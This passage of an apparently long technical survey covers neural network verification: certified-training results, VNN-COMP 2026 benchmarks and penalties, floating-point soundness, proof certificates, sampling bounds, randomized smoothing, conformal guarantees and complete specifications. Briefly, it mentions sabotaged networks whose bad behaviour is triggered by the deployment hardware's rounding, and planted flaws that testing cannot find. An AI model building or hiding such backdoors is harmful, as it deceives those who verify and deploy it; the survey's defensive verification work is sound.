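Certified training is supposed to make networks easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested this on six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes verified and adversarial losses. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the permitted region.

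| Images and permitted change ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
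| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 remained unsolved. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 832 hours of computing time, or nearly 35 days.

These gaps can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 has a higher certified accuracy than the wide network. But its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04%, if none of the unsolved images are robust, to 72.62%, if all of them are. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust and merely harder to verify.

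A larger permitted change did not produce more unsolved queries. The networks trained for 8/255 had the fewest unsolved queries, but their robustness came with lower accuracy instead of longer computing time, and they misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images.

Kaulen turned the hardest part of this experiment into a competition benchmark. For each network he picked ten queries: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it hadn't settled. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries and Vibecheck 33. NeuralSAT came third with 20. SuperSimple found 11 violations, as many as the two leading tools, but didn't prove any properties.

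### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers use operations that aren't piecewise linear. These layers multiply computed values by each other and apply softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The ViT benchmark contains two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. Its proposers made them small enough to verify, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind. The networks label about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Each query allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. The proposers removed images for which an attack succeeded or a CROWN-like method gave an easy proof.

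α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck 111. A tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved, at roughly a second each, including dozens that no other tool settled. ACT received full points, because the rules treat a proof as correct unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. That is weak confirmation here. The proposers themselves warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, since they filtered out the images with known counterexamples. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. Its result may be a real advance, but the competition can't distinguish that from an undetected error.

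safeNLP is the only language benchmark in the regular track, and its proofs cover a small classifier rather than a language model. Sentence-BERT, a language model, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The classifier, a network with 128 hidden neurons, then labels the list, for example by whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. To build a query, the proposers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted every version into numbers and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

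The tools found violations for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. As with MetaRoom, a violation may be a point that no real sentence produces. A proof covers a new rewording only if Sentence-BERT places that rewording inside the box, which the query does not guarantee.

Work on verifying language models is at an earlier stage. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), in which members of the NeuralSAT team work towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a way of representing a set of possible neuron values so that a program can pass the whole set through a network.

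### Memory and multiple graphics processors

Memory, as well as time, limits verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) takes methods that AI companies use to train large models on many graphics processors and uses them to run α,β-CROWN on two.

The first method, tensor parallelism, gives each processor half of every weight matrix and half of the matrices that CROWN builds during its backward pass. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, however, the method produced much looser bounds. CROWN needs limits on the hidden neurons before it can choose its lines, and computing them well would require constant communication between the processors, so the method used interval bounds for those neurons instead.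 The final bounds stayed sound but moved by up to about 6 units in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits the weights across processors only for storage. The processors assemble each layer's full matrix before calculating with it and discard it afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%.

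Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where the verifier keeps a separate slope α for each undecided neuron, for each output it is bounding and for each subproblem in the current batch. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, these slopes took about 1.5 GB. Splitting the weights between two processors saved no memory and added about 4 MB for communication. One of the ViT networks had 0.3 MB of weights, but its memory use peaked at about 1 GB on each processor after only ten rounds of branching.

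This helps explain why small networks can exhaust a large machine's resources. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step should be to divide the slopes among processors. Until then, adding processors to store the weights will do little for the hard queries that need branching.

### Wrong answers

A user who relies on a proof also needs to know how often verifiers are wrong. In the regular track, the organisers penalised 1,135 answers. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of them, partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and five other tools 28 in total. These penalties cover both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, so the total doesn't show how many unsafe networks were declared safe.

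The penalties for incorrect answers changed the ranking. NeuralSAT answered 963 safeNLP queries correctly and 86 incorrectly, but the penalties made its total negative, so it scored zero on that benchmark. It also scored zero on SoundnessBench, which has planted counterexamples. If it had answered "unknown" on the queries it got wrong, it would have gained about 140 points and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

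The 2026 round needed a new rule for what counts as a wrong result. Earlier rounds allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the input limits. For the small network from the first section, y ≤ 2 holds on the whole square, but the point x1 = 1.0001, x2 = 1, just outside it, gives y = 2.0002. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could prove the property and another could refute it, and both would be correct.

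A counterexample's input must now satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise tools that reported a proof.

This procedure can catch a false proof only when some tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks reduce this problem because their proposers built in known answers. One consists of logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, translated into networks. The other is SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and received its only penalty. Vibecheck found 39 and received none, while PyRAT found 7. For the remaining benchmarks, agreement between tools is the main evidence that a proof is correct, but tools that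 use the same library can all be affected by its errors.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Because deployed programs round their results, Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce, given its number format, hardware and order of operations.

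Careful rounding inside the verifier gives only the first kind. For example, if a verifier computes the earlier sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision, the usual 64-bit format, and subtracts first, it gets the interval [1, 1]. This interval contains the exact answer but not 0, which a program outputs if it adds from left to right.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would again return 1. The verifier can miss the deployed result if it doesn't know the order in which the deployed program adds. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover that result if the verifier follows an order of addition that produces the lowest or highest possible value. But the program's order can change from run to run, because parallel hardware combines partial sums as they become available. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways, and a neuron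 in an image classifier may add hundreds. This is one reason practical soundness takes far more computation.

The number format matters in the same way. 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The sabotaged networks from the first section can exploit either difference, so the target machine, rather than any particular input, triggers their bad behaviour.

For a network that wasn't built to fool the verifier, rounding is probably most dangerous when the proved margin is tiny, since ordinary rounding differences are small. Engineers can require a margin larger than the rounding error they expect, but they then need a reliable limit on that error. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point and has a rounding error that can be bounded in advance. Among the teams in the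 competition, PyRAT's claims that its tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but the tool's 2026 description limits the claim to ordinary processors, and the team ran it on a machine with a graphics processor.

### Proof certificates

To guard against errors in its own code, a verifier can output a proof certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check without repeating the search. A counterexample already serves this purpose when the property is violated, but a certificate that the property holds has to list the cases and justify the bound in each.

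The small network's proof of y ≤ 2.5 needs only three entries:

- If h1 is inactive, y = h2, and the upper line for h2 gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If h1 is active and h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If both are active, y = 2x1. Doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, then multiplies the inequalities by the stated multipliers and adds them. It can do this arithmetic with exact fractions. Its result doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers, so a bug in that code can't make a false proof pass.

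The overhead grows with the number of cases. On the image classifier in Wang and colleagues' experiment, β-CROWN with its better splitting rule examined an average of about 208,000 subproblems per query. If each split creates two parts, roughly half of the subproblems are final cases, and a certificate would need about 100,000 sets of multipliers, each covering many neurons. The verifier has to store all of these sets, and the checker has to process them. If the verifier uses floating-point arithmetic, a bound that only just proved a case may also fail in exact arithmetic, and the verifier must then tighten the bound or split the case again.

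VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal as research on generating them grows. A certificate would let users trust a result from any tool, including one written mostly by an AI agent, as long as they trust the checker. The proof would still be about the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, unless the checker also modelled the rounding in the deployed program.

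## Guarantees from sampled inputs and outputs

The proofs in the previous sections all rely on the network's weights. If the owner keeps the weights secret, or the model is too large for any verifier, it is still possible to run the network and measure how often it fails. These measurements come with exact confidence levels, but they describe typical inputs and don't cover every input as a proof does.

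### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from some distribution, runs the network on each, and records whether the output violates the property. Let p be the true failure rate, which is the probability that an input from this distribution violates the property, and let q be the share of violations in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by e or more:

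P(|q − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²).

If the tester accepts a probability d of being wrong, the right side must be at most d. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For e = 0.01 and d = 0.001, this is 7.60 / 0.0002, or about 38,000 runs. The tester then knows the failure rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. Increasing the confidence by lowering d to one in a million raises the number of runs only to about 72,500, whereas doubling the precision by halving e quadruples it.

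For the small network from the first section, the property y ≤ 1.5 fails on 9/64 (14.1%) of the square. A tester who drew 38,000 uniformly random points would almost certainly get an estimate between 13.1% and 15.1%, without knowing anything about the hidden neurons.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has, because the inequality concerns only the share of runs that fail. The same 38,000 runs are enough for a network with two inputs or for one that takes the 150,528 values of a large colour image. With input splitting, by contrast, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

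The result applies only to inputs from the distribution that the tester sampled, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Consider a classifier of 784-pixel images whose margin changes by the same amount w for each unit of brightness in any pixel. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the worst image lowers the margin by 784wε. Suppose the margin starts at half of that, 392wε. An attacker can change the label by shifting every pixel by ε in the damaging direction. In a random image from the same region, most of the changes cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a changed label is below 1 in 10^42, so a tester who samples at random will almost certainly never see a failure.

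The inequality also requires the tester to fix the property before looking at the sample. The toolbox in *SAVER* (2024) relaxes this requirement with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which gives the same sample size but holds for all thresholds at once. With the same 38,000 runs, a tester could estimate how often y exceeds 1.5, 1.6 and every other limit, all to within one percentage point. SAVER uses a signed distance to measure how far an output is inside or outside the acceptable set. If too few outputs fall inside, it can enlarge the set until the required probability is met.

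### Rare failures

An error of one percentage point is far too large for a system that should almost never fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Requiring this to be at most d gives, for small p,

n ≥ ln(1/d) / p.

The tester needs about 6.9 million runs without a failure to conclude with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. The earlier formula requires 3.8 trillion runs to estimate the rate to within one in a million, because it must hold for every failure rate, including rates near 50%, where estimates vary most. If one run fails, the tester needs about 9.2 million runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

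No number of runs can rule out a single bad input. The small network violates the property y < 2 only along the edge x1 = 1, where it outputs exactly 2. Because the edge has no area, a uniformly random point has probability zero of landing on it, and the tester would correctly estimate a failure rate of zero even though the property is false.

Choosing the inputs more cleverly doesn't help, since another network could match every observed output and still violate the property elsewhere. The tester can exclude such networks only with further information, such as a limit on how fast the output changes. If the tester knew the small network's Lipschitz constant was 2, one run at the centre of the square would prove y ≤ 2.5. The output there is 0 and no point in the square is more than 1 away, so y can't exceed 2. But the tester can't determine the constant from outputs alone, and computing it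 from the weights is NP-hard in general. Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, a tester can't find some planted flaws with any feasible number of queries.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a guarantee for every input in a region if the engineer is willing to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to x:

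g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label, and suppose it is above 1/2. Then g gives the same label at every point closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

in L2 distance, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 1.16.

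The proof compares the noise around x with the noise around a shifted input x + δ. The two clouds of noisy inputs overlap, so the label's probability can't drop suddenly. It drops most if f separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and even then it is still

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R. The argument covers the worst possible f, so it does not depend on the weights or the architecture. For the same reason, a larger radius cannot be proved from p_A alone.

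The guarantee also doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. The classifier adds the noise itself, so the noise distribution is known exactly, and the guarantee covers a shift chosen by an attacker as well as a random one.

In practice p_A has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues run f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label, then on another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on that label's probability with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is not above 1/2, the procedure returns no label. On one graphics processor, this took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

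The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million samples. More noise also gives a larger radius, but it makes the images harder to classify. The following ImageNet results use the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy of g | Certified accuracy | σ |
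|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

At the time, no other certification method had worked on full-size ImageNet images. But these radii are small if the change is spread over the whole image. A radius of 1.0 allows a single value to change by all 255 brightness steps, 1,000 values by 8 steps each, or all 150,528 values by about two thirds of a step each. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with results for an L-infinity distance of 1/255 or 2/255.

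The guarantee covers only g, not f. Suppose f labels every image "7" except those in a region so thin that the noise almost never lands there. Then g has a large certified radius around every image, but f still misclassifies the images in the thin region, which may include x. If f is a linear classifier with two labels, however, f and g are identical.

Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy g, which runs f many times for each answer. With 100 runs, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the procedure abstain often by moving an input close to the edge of the certified radius, where two labels are almost equally likely.

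The base classifier also has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) reduces the training needed by fine-tuning a small part of an existing model. It also describes an earlier solution, denoised smoothing, which removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier.

### Conformal guarantees

The verification tool NNV and its Python successor n2v offer another kind of probabilistic result, based on conformal inference, which uses a sample to construct a set that will contain most future outputs. *Conformal Prediction Setup*, from VeriVITAL, the laboratory that develops both tools, describes NNV's procedure. The tool samples inputs from the permitted region and trains a simple surrogate network to imitate the original. It then measures the surrogate's errors and checks the property on the surrogate's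 outputs, allowing for those errors.

The tool sets the allowance using a fresh calibration sample of m inputs. It calculates a score for each input, such as the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, then sorts the scores and uses the ℓ-th smallest as the allowance. If the aim is to cover 99.9% of future inputs, the allowance is too small only if at most m − ℓ of the calibration scores fall in the top 0.1% of the distribution. The binomial formula gives the probability of this.

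If the tool uses the largest score, the chance is 0.999^m, as in the calculation for rare failures, and 6,905 samples give 99.9% confidence. Using the second-largest score takes 9,230 samples for the same confidence but makes the result less sensitive to a single extreme error. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples for each of three queries about TinyYOLO, an object-detection network. NNV reported all three properties as verified, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each.

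Such a verdict means that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the random draw of the calibration sample, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. The set contains no forbidden outputs, but up to one input in a thousand may produce an output outside it, and that output may be forbidden. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* therefore describes the property as verified with high probability under a given distribution, rather than for all perturbations.

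The method is most useful for networks with very large outputs. One segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene, produces 256 × 512 × 19 scores, about 2.5 million. Separate guarantees for each pixel would be of little use together, because the limit on the chance that any of them fails is the sum of their failure probabilities. With 131,072 pixels and a 0.1% chance of failure for each, that sum is far above 100%. A conformal score can measure the largest error over the whole output, so one allowance covers every pixel.

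Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, found two problems with the surrogate. If it imitates the original network badly, the allowance is so large that the result is useless. When many pixels varied, NNV also ran out of time or memory analysing the surrogate. They replaced the surrogate with a "clipping block" at the end of the original network, which keeps outputs within the smallest convex shape around a set of sampled outputs. The block needs no training and works for changes to the whole image.

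The choice of surrogate affects how well the method handles attacks. For the 784-pixel classifier described earlier, an accurate linear surrogate would reveal the violation because the tool calculates the surrogate's outputs over the whole region. A shape built from sampled outputs would miss the violation because no sample would come near it.

In VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and n2v received no penalties. The published results don't separate their probabilistic verdicts from their proofs.

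### SobolBox and unsound proofs

SobolBox, the black-box tool from the first section, searches for extreme outputs instead of estimating a failure rate. It starts from the points of a Sobol sequence, which fill the region more evenly than random points do, and then refines the most promising ones with two optimisation methods.

SobolBox's "unsat" answers are unsound because its search may miss the most extreme outputs. For example, the small network's outputs range from 0 to 2, but a search might find only 0 to 1.97 and wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 1.99. On this network the optimiser would soon reach 2, because y keeps rising towards the edge, but in other networks the extremes can lie where nothing guides the search. The sample-size formulas don't apply, because they require independent random inputs and SobolBox chooses its points deliberately.

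Ladner and colleagues report that SobolBox came twelfth of the thirteen tools. It settled 559 queries correctly by the competition's rules, with 355 violations and 204 "unsat" answers. The table compares some of its results with the number of violated and apparently true properties in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Violations found | "Unsat" answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
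| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 12 of 12 | 20 of 20 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 1 of 1 | 59 of 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 42 of 47 | 115 of 139 |
| cGAN | 5 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 203 of 662 | 0 of 418 |
| Collins RUL | 400 to 800 | 17 of 17 | 1 of 45 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 93 |

All but one of SobolBox's accepted "unsat" answers came from benchmarks with two to five inputs, where a search can cover the region fairly densely. Its weak result on safeNLP may partly reflect the limit of 20 seconds per query. On ACAS Xu, it usually took about 66 seconds to return "unsat", while α,β-CROWN, which uses the network's weights, proved most of the same properties in under three seconds.

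SobolBox gave two wrong answers on cGAN, the image-generator benchmark, probably on the two violated properties it missed. The results don't show whether it reported them as proved or gave faulty counterexamples. The penalties outweighed its 19 correct answers and reduced its cGAN score to zero. SobolBox did not enter SoundnessBench, whose planted counterexamples are designed to escape this kind of search.

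## Complete functional specifications

A complete functional specification defines which outputs are acceptable for every input in the intended domain, whereas most of the properties described so far do not determine the right answer. Researchers have written complete specifications for some networks, including networks used as database indexes and one that estimates a camera's position. There is a serious argument that nobody can write such a specification for tasks like recognising handwriting.

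### Robustness and correctness

A classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust, so some definitions count only pictures that the network labels correctly. Local robustness still depends on the assumption that no change within ε turns the picture into a different digit. If a change of that size can turn a 3 into an 8, the property requires the network to label the 8 as a 3.

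*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested how often this happens with MNIST digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for the training image of a different digit that came closest to it after small shifts and rotations. The program then changed the test image towards that training image by up to ε per pixel. The team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

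At ε = 0.3, the alteration succeeded for 21% of the automatic images and 26% of the handmade ones. At ε = 0.4, it succeeded for 37% and 88%. A limit of 0.4 is enough to draw a visible grey stroke on a black background and to fade a white stroke to a brightness of 0.6. At ε = 0.5, every pixel can reach a brightness of 0.5, so the region around every digit contains the same uniformly grey picture. No classifier can then be robust around both of two digits with different labels.

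The team then tested a network proven to give the correct label throughout the region for at least 87% of test images at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic images for that distance, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even where most people think that label no longer fits.

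Robustness training seems to make this problem worse. On the automatically generated images at ε = 0.3 that had changed people's labels, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained against attacks of the same size never did. These percentages come from a small set of images, but *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern with a different network and 100 of the earlier study's handmade images. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9% and lowered its agreement with people from 80% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of altered image at once gave 79% accuracy and 71% agreement, a better balance but below the best figure on each measure. The paper also reports that the program that generates the automatic images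 often mislabels them. This is a problem for anyone who trains on those labels, but the 2020 results relied on people's labels.

MNIST is unusual because networks can be robust to very large changes in its simple images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for the same effect in CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 8/255, a standard distance for that dataset. Their most robust network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network.

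So at least 7% of the test images appear to have a nearby version that people would label differently or could not label at all. A network proved robust on every test image at 8/255 would have to give those versions the original label. Three raters from one laboratory are not enough to establish a precise figure, and the study doesn't show how common the problem is at smaller distances such as 2/255.

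A different way of measuring distance could avoid the problem if it always placed two pictures of the same digit closer together than two pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as recognising the digits, because anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by storing one example of each digit and finding the nearest one. Simple distances such as L-infinity are therefore approximations. If ε is small, a robustness proof leaves out many harmless changes, and if ε is large, the region includes other digits. Even with a well-chosen ε, new pictures usually lie outside the regions that robustness proofs cover (the next section gives measured distances).

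### Why a complete specification may be out of reach

The difficulty of finding the right distance is one instance of a broader argument:

- A complete specification has to settle which outputs are right for every input.
- Anybody who can write such a specification can also program the task.
- People train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

If all three claims are true, no task that needs a neural network has a complete specification. Albarghouthi's remark that nobody can define a cat mathematically is a short version of the same argument. The argument is convincing for cats, but each claim is weaker than it looks.

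A complete specification can accept more than one output for the same input, such as any estimate within 10 centimetres of the true position, or any of several equally good plans. It covers only the intended domain, which may be a small part of all the inputs the network could receive. For an image network, that domain might be the views from one camera on one road. Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise and fall outside it.

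A complete specification is not always a practical program, because a way to check an answer is not necessarily a practical way to find one. Suppose a network must take a satisfiable logic formula and output an assignment that makes it true. The specification is short, and a program can quickly check any proposed assignment. The specification also gives us a program that finds an answer by trying every assignment until one passes, but for a formula with 144 variables, that could take 2^144 attempts, or about 2 × 10^43. A fast network for this task would therefore be valuable even though its specification is easy to write.

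### Power flow: answers that are easy to check

Electricity grid operators face a practical version of this problem, called AC optimal power flow. They have to set generators and voltages to meet demand at the lowest cost. Finding the best settings is difficult, but checking whether proposed settings obey the physical constraints only requires putting them into known equations.

One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks uses these equations as a specification. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a network receives the demand and predicts a solution. A second component, attached to the first, calculates how far the prediction violates each constraint:

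- The power entering and leaving each junction has to balance.
- The flow on each line has to stay within its limits.
- Each generator has to stay within its operating range.
- Each voltage has to stay within its permitted range.

The verifier has to prove that the largest violation stays below a tolerance for every level of demand in a region. This doesn't require knowing the right solution for any particular demand. The second component contains sines, cosines and squares because the first version of the VNN-LIB language couldn't express them.

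This specification is still incomplete. It covers only the surroundings of a demand profile for which a feasible solution is known to exist. It also accepts a prediction that obeys the physics and wastes a great deal of money. To rule that out, the specification would need a further condition:

for every demand x and every feasible solution s: cost(f(x)) ≤ cost(s) + t

where t is the extra cost that the operator is willing to accept. The condition fits on one line, but it is much harder to verify because the verifier has to consider every alternative solution as well as every demand.

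The proposers also adjusted the tolerance and the size of the region according to whether a simple attack could find a counterexample. This produces suitably difficult queries, but a proof that the violation stays within the tolerance doesn't mean that a grid operator would accept a violation of that size.

### Learned database indexes

Engineers sometimes train a network for a task they already know how to program, because the existing procedure is slow or uses too much memory. The procedure can then serve as the specification. Finding the largest number in a list is also easy to program, and a later section describes proofs about a small transformer trained to do it.

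A database index is one example. It finds the position of a given key, such as a customer number, in records sorted by that key. The usual index is a B-tree, which narrows the search step by step. A learned index is a network that predicts the position from the key, and the database then searches the records near the prediction. This works only if the prediction is never off by more than a known number of positions.

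Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, express this requirement as a complete specification. Let K[i] be the i-th stored key, DB(K[i]) its position and ε the permitted error. For every i,

K[i] ≤ key ≤ K[i+1] ⇒ DB(K[i]) − ε ≤ f(key) ≤ DB(K[i+1]) + ε.

For example, suppose the keys 35 and 90 are at positions 8 and 9, and ε is 2. For every key from 35 to 90, the network has to output a number between 6 and 11. This includes keys that aren't in the database, such as 60, because users can search for those too, and the database has to establish that they are missing. Testing only the stored keys would not check the gaps between them, where the network's output could jump.

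Wei and colleagues' system, Ouroboros, alternates between training and verification. When the verifier finds a key with too large an error, the system looks up the key's correct position, adds the pair to the training data and trains again. It can always do this for an index because the correct position of every key is known. With 120,000 keys and ε = 1,000, training and verifying an index of small networks took 47 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for training alone. A single larger network for 145,000 keys took four hours. When the team instead added a penalty to the training loss for breaking the bounds, that network still hadn't passed verification after 24 hours.

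The effective input dimension is 1, so each query is easy, but there are many. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *NN4SysBench*, needed about 150,000 pairs of input and output ranges to cover the keys of one database. They suggest a shorter specification that combines an error bound at the stored keys with monotonicity. If the prediction never falls as the key rises, the prediction for a missing key must lie between those for the stored keys on either side, so missing keys need no separate check.

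A complete proof doesn't make the network a good index. With ε = 1,000, the database may have to search 2,001 positions, which takes a binary search up to 11 comparisons. Searching all 120,000 keys without any index would take up to 17. Wei and colleagues also compared several indexes on another set of 150,000 keys:

| Index | Time for one prediction or lookup | Memory | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
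| Verified network | 351 microseconds | 47 KB | 906 positions |
| Network without verification | 377 microseconds | 47 KB | 905 positions |
| RMI, a hierarchy of simple models | 0.041 microseconds | 49 KB | 8 positions |
| B-tree | 0.195 microseconds | 337 KB | none |

The networks ran on a graphics processor and the other indexes on an ordinary processor. Verification did not reduce speed or accuracy, but the B-tree was about 1,800 times as fast as the network for a single lookup. The network did better when processing many keys at once, and it used a seventh of the B-tree's memory. For a single numerical key, the RMI was better than the network on every measure except memory, where it used 2 KB more. Wei and colleagues expect networks to be more useful for keys with several dimensions, which simple models handle badly.

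The specification also changes with the data. Inserting a key near the beginning of the database moves every later record by one position, so a proof about the old database may not hold for the new one.

Other networks inside computer systems have no such specification. Wei and colleagues also trained a network that predicts whether a storage drive will respond quickly or slowly. The drive's workings are too complicated to specify the right prediction in every situation, so the team required only that a longer queue never lead the network to predict a faster response. Lin and colleagues call many of the specifications in their collection "better-to-obey" and consider how to design good specifications an open question.

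### Lookup tables and known controllers

The ACAS Xu networks replaced a lookup table, so a reference answer existed for every entry. The ten standard properties use little of this information. A complete specification would compare each network with the table everywhere.

Checking that the network matches the table at the table's own entries does not require a verifier. There are finitely many entries, so a program can run the network on each one and compare the results. To check inputs between entries, engineers first have to decide which scores the table implies there, for example those of the nearest entry. The verifier can then check the region around each entry with a single query.

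Requiring the network to give the same advisory as the table everywhere would be too strict. Where the table switches from "weak left" to "strong left", the two scores may be almost equal, and a tiny error in the network slightly moves the point where it switches. A more practical rule accepts any advisory whose score in the table is within some tolerance of the best score. With five inputs, the number of queries would still grow with the fifth power of the table's resolution.

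A network that matches the table also reproduces the table's mistakes. Even a good match on every decision doesn't guarantee safety over a whole encounter, because each turn changes the situation in which the network makes its next decision. *AutoSpec* (2024) cites a study that analysed an early ACAS Xu prototype together with the aircraft's motion and found its compressed networks unsafe. The paper also describes the need for handwritten specifications as a limit on current verification methods.

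If a network replaces a controller c that engineers can write as a formula, the specification is |f(x) − c(x)| ≤ ε over the whole operating range. The closest example in VNN-COMP works in the opposite direction. The LinearizeNN benchmark starts with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and its proposers approximated this network with a set of linear formulas, each for its own region. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that control the appearance of the camera image. In each region, the verifier has to prove that

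Ax + b + u_low ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u_high

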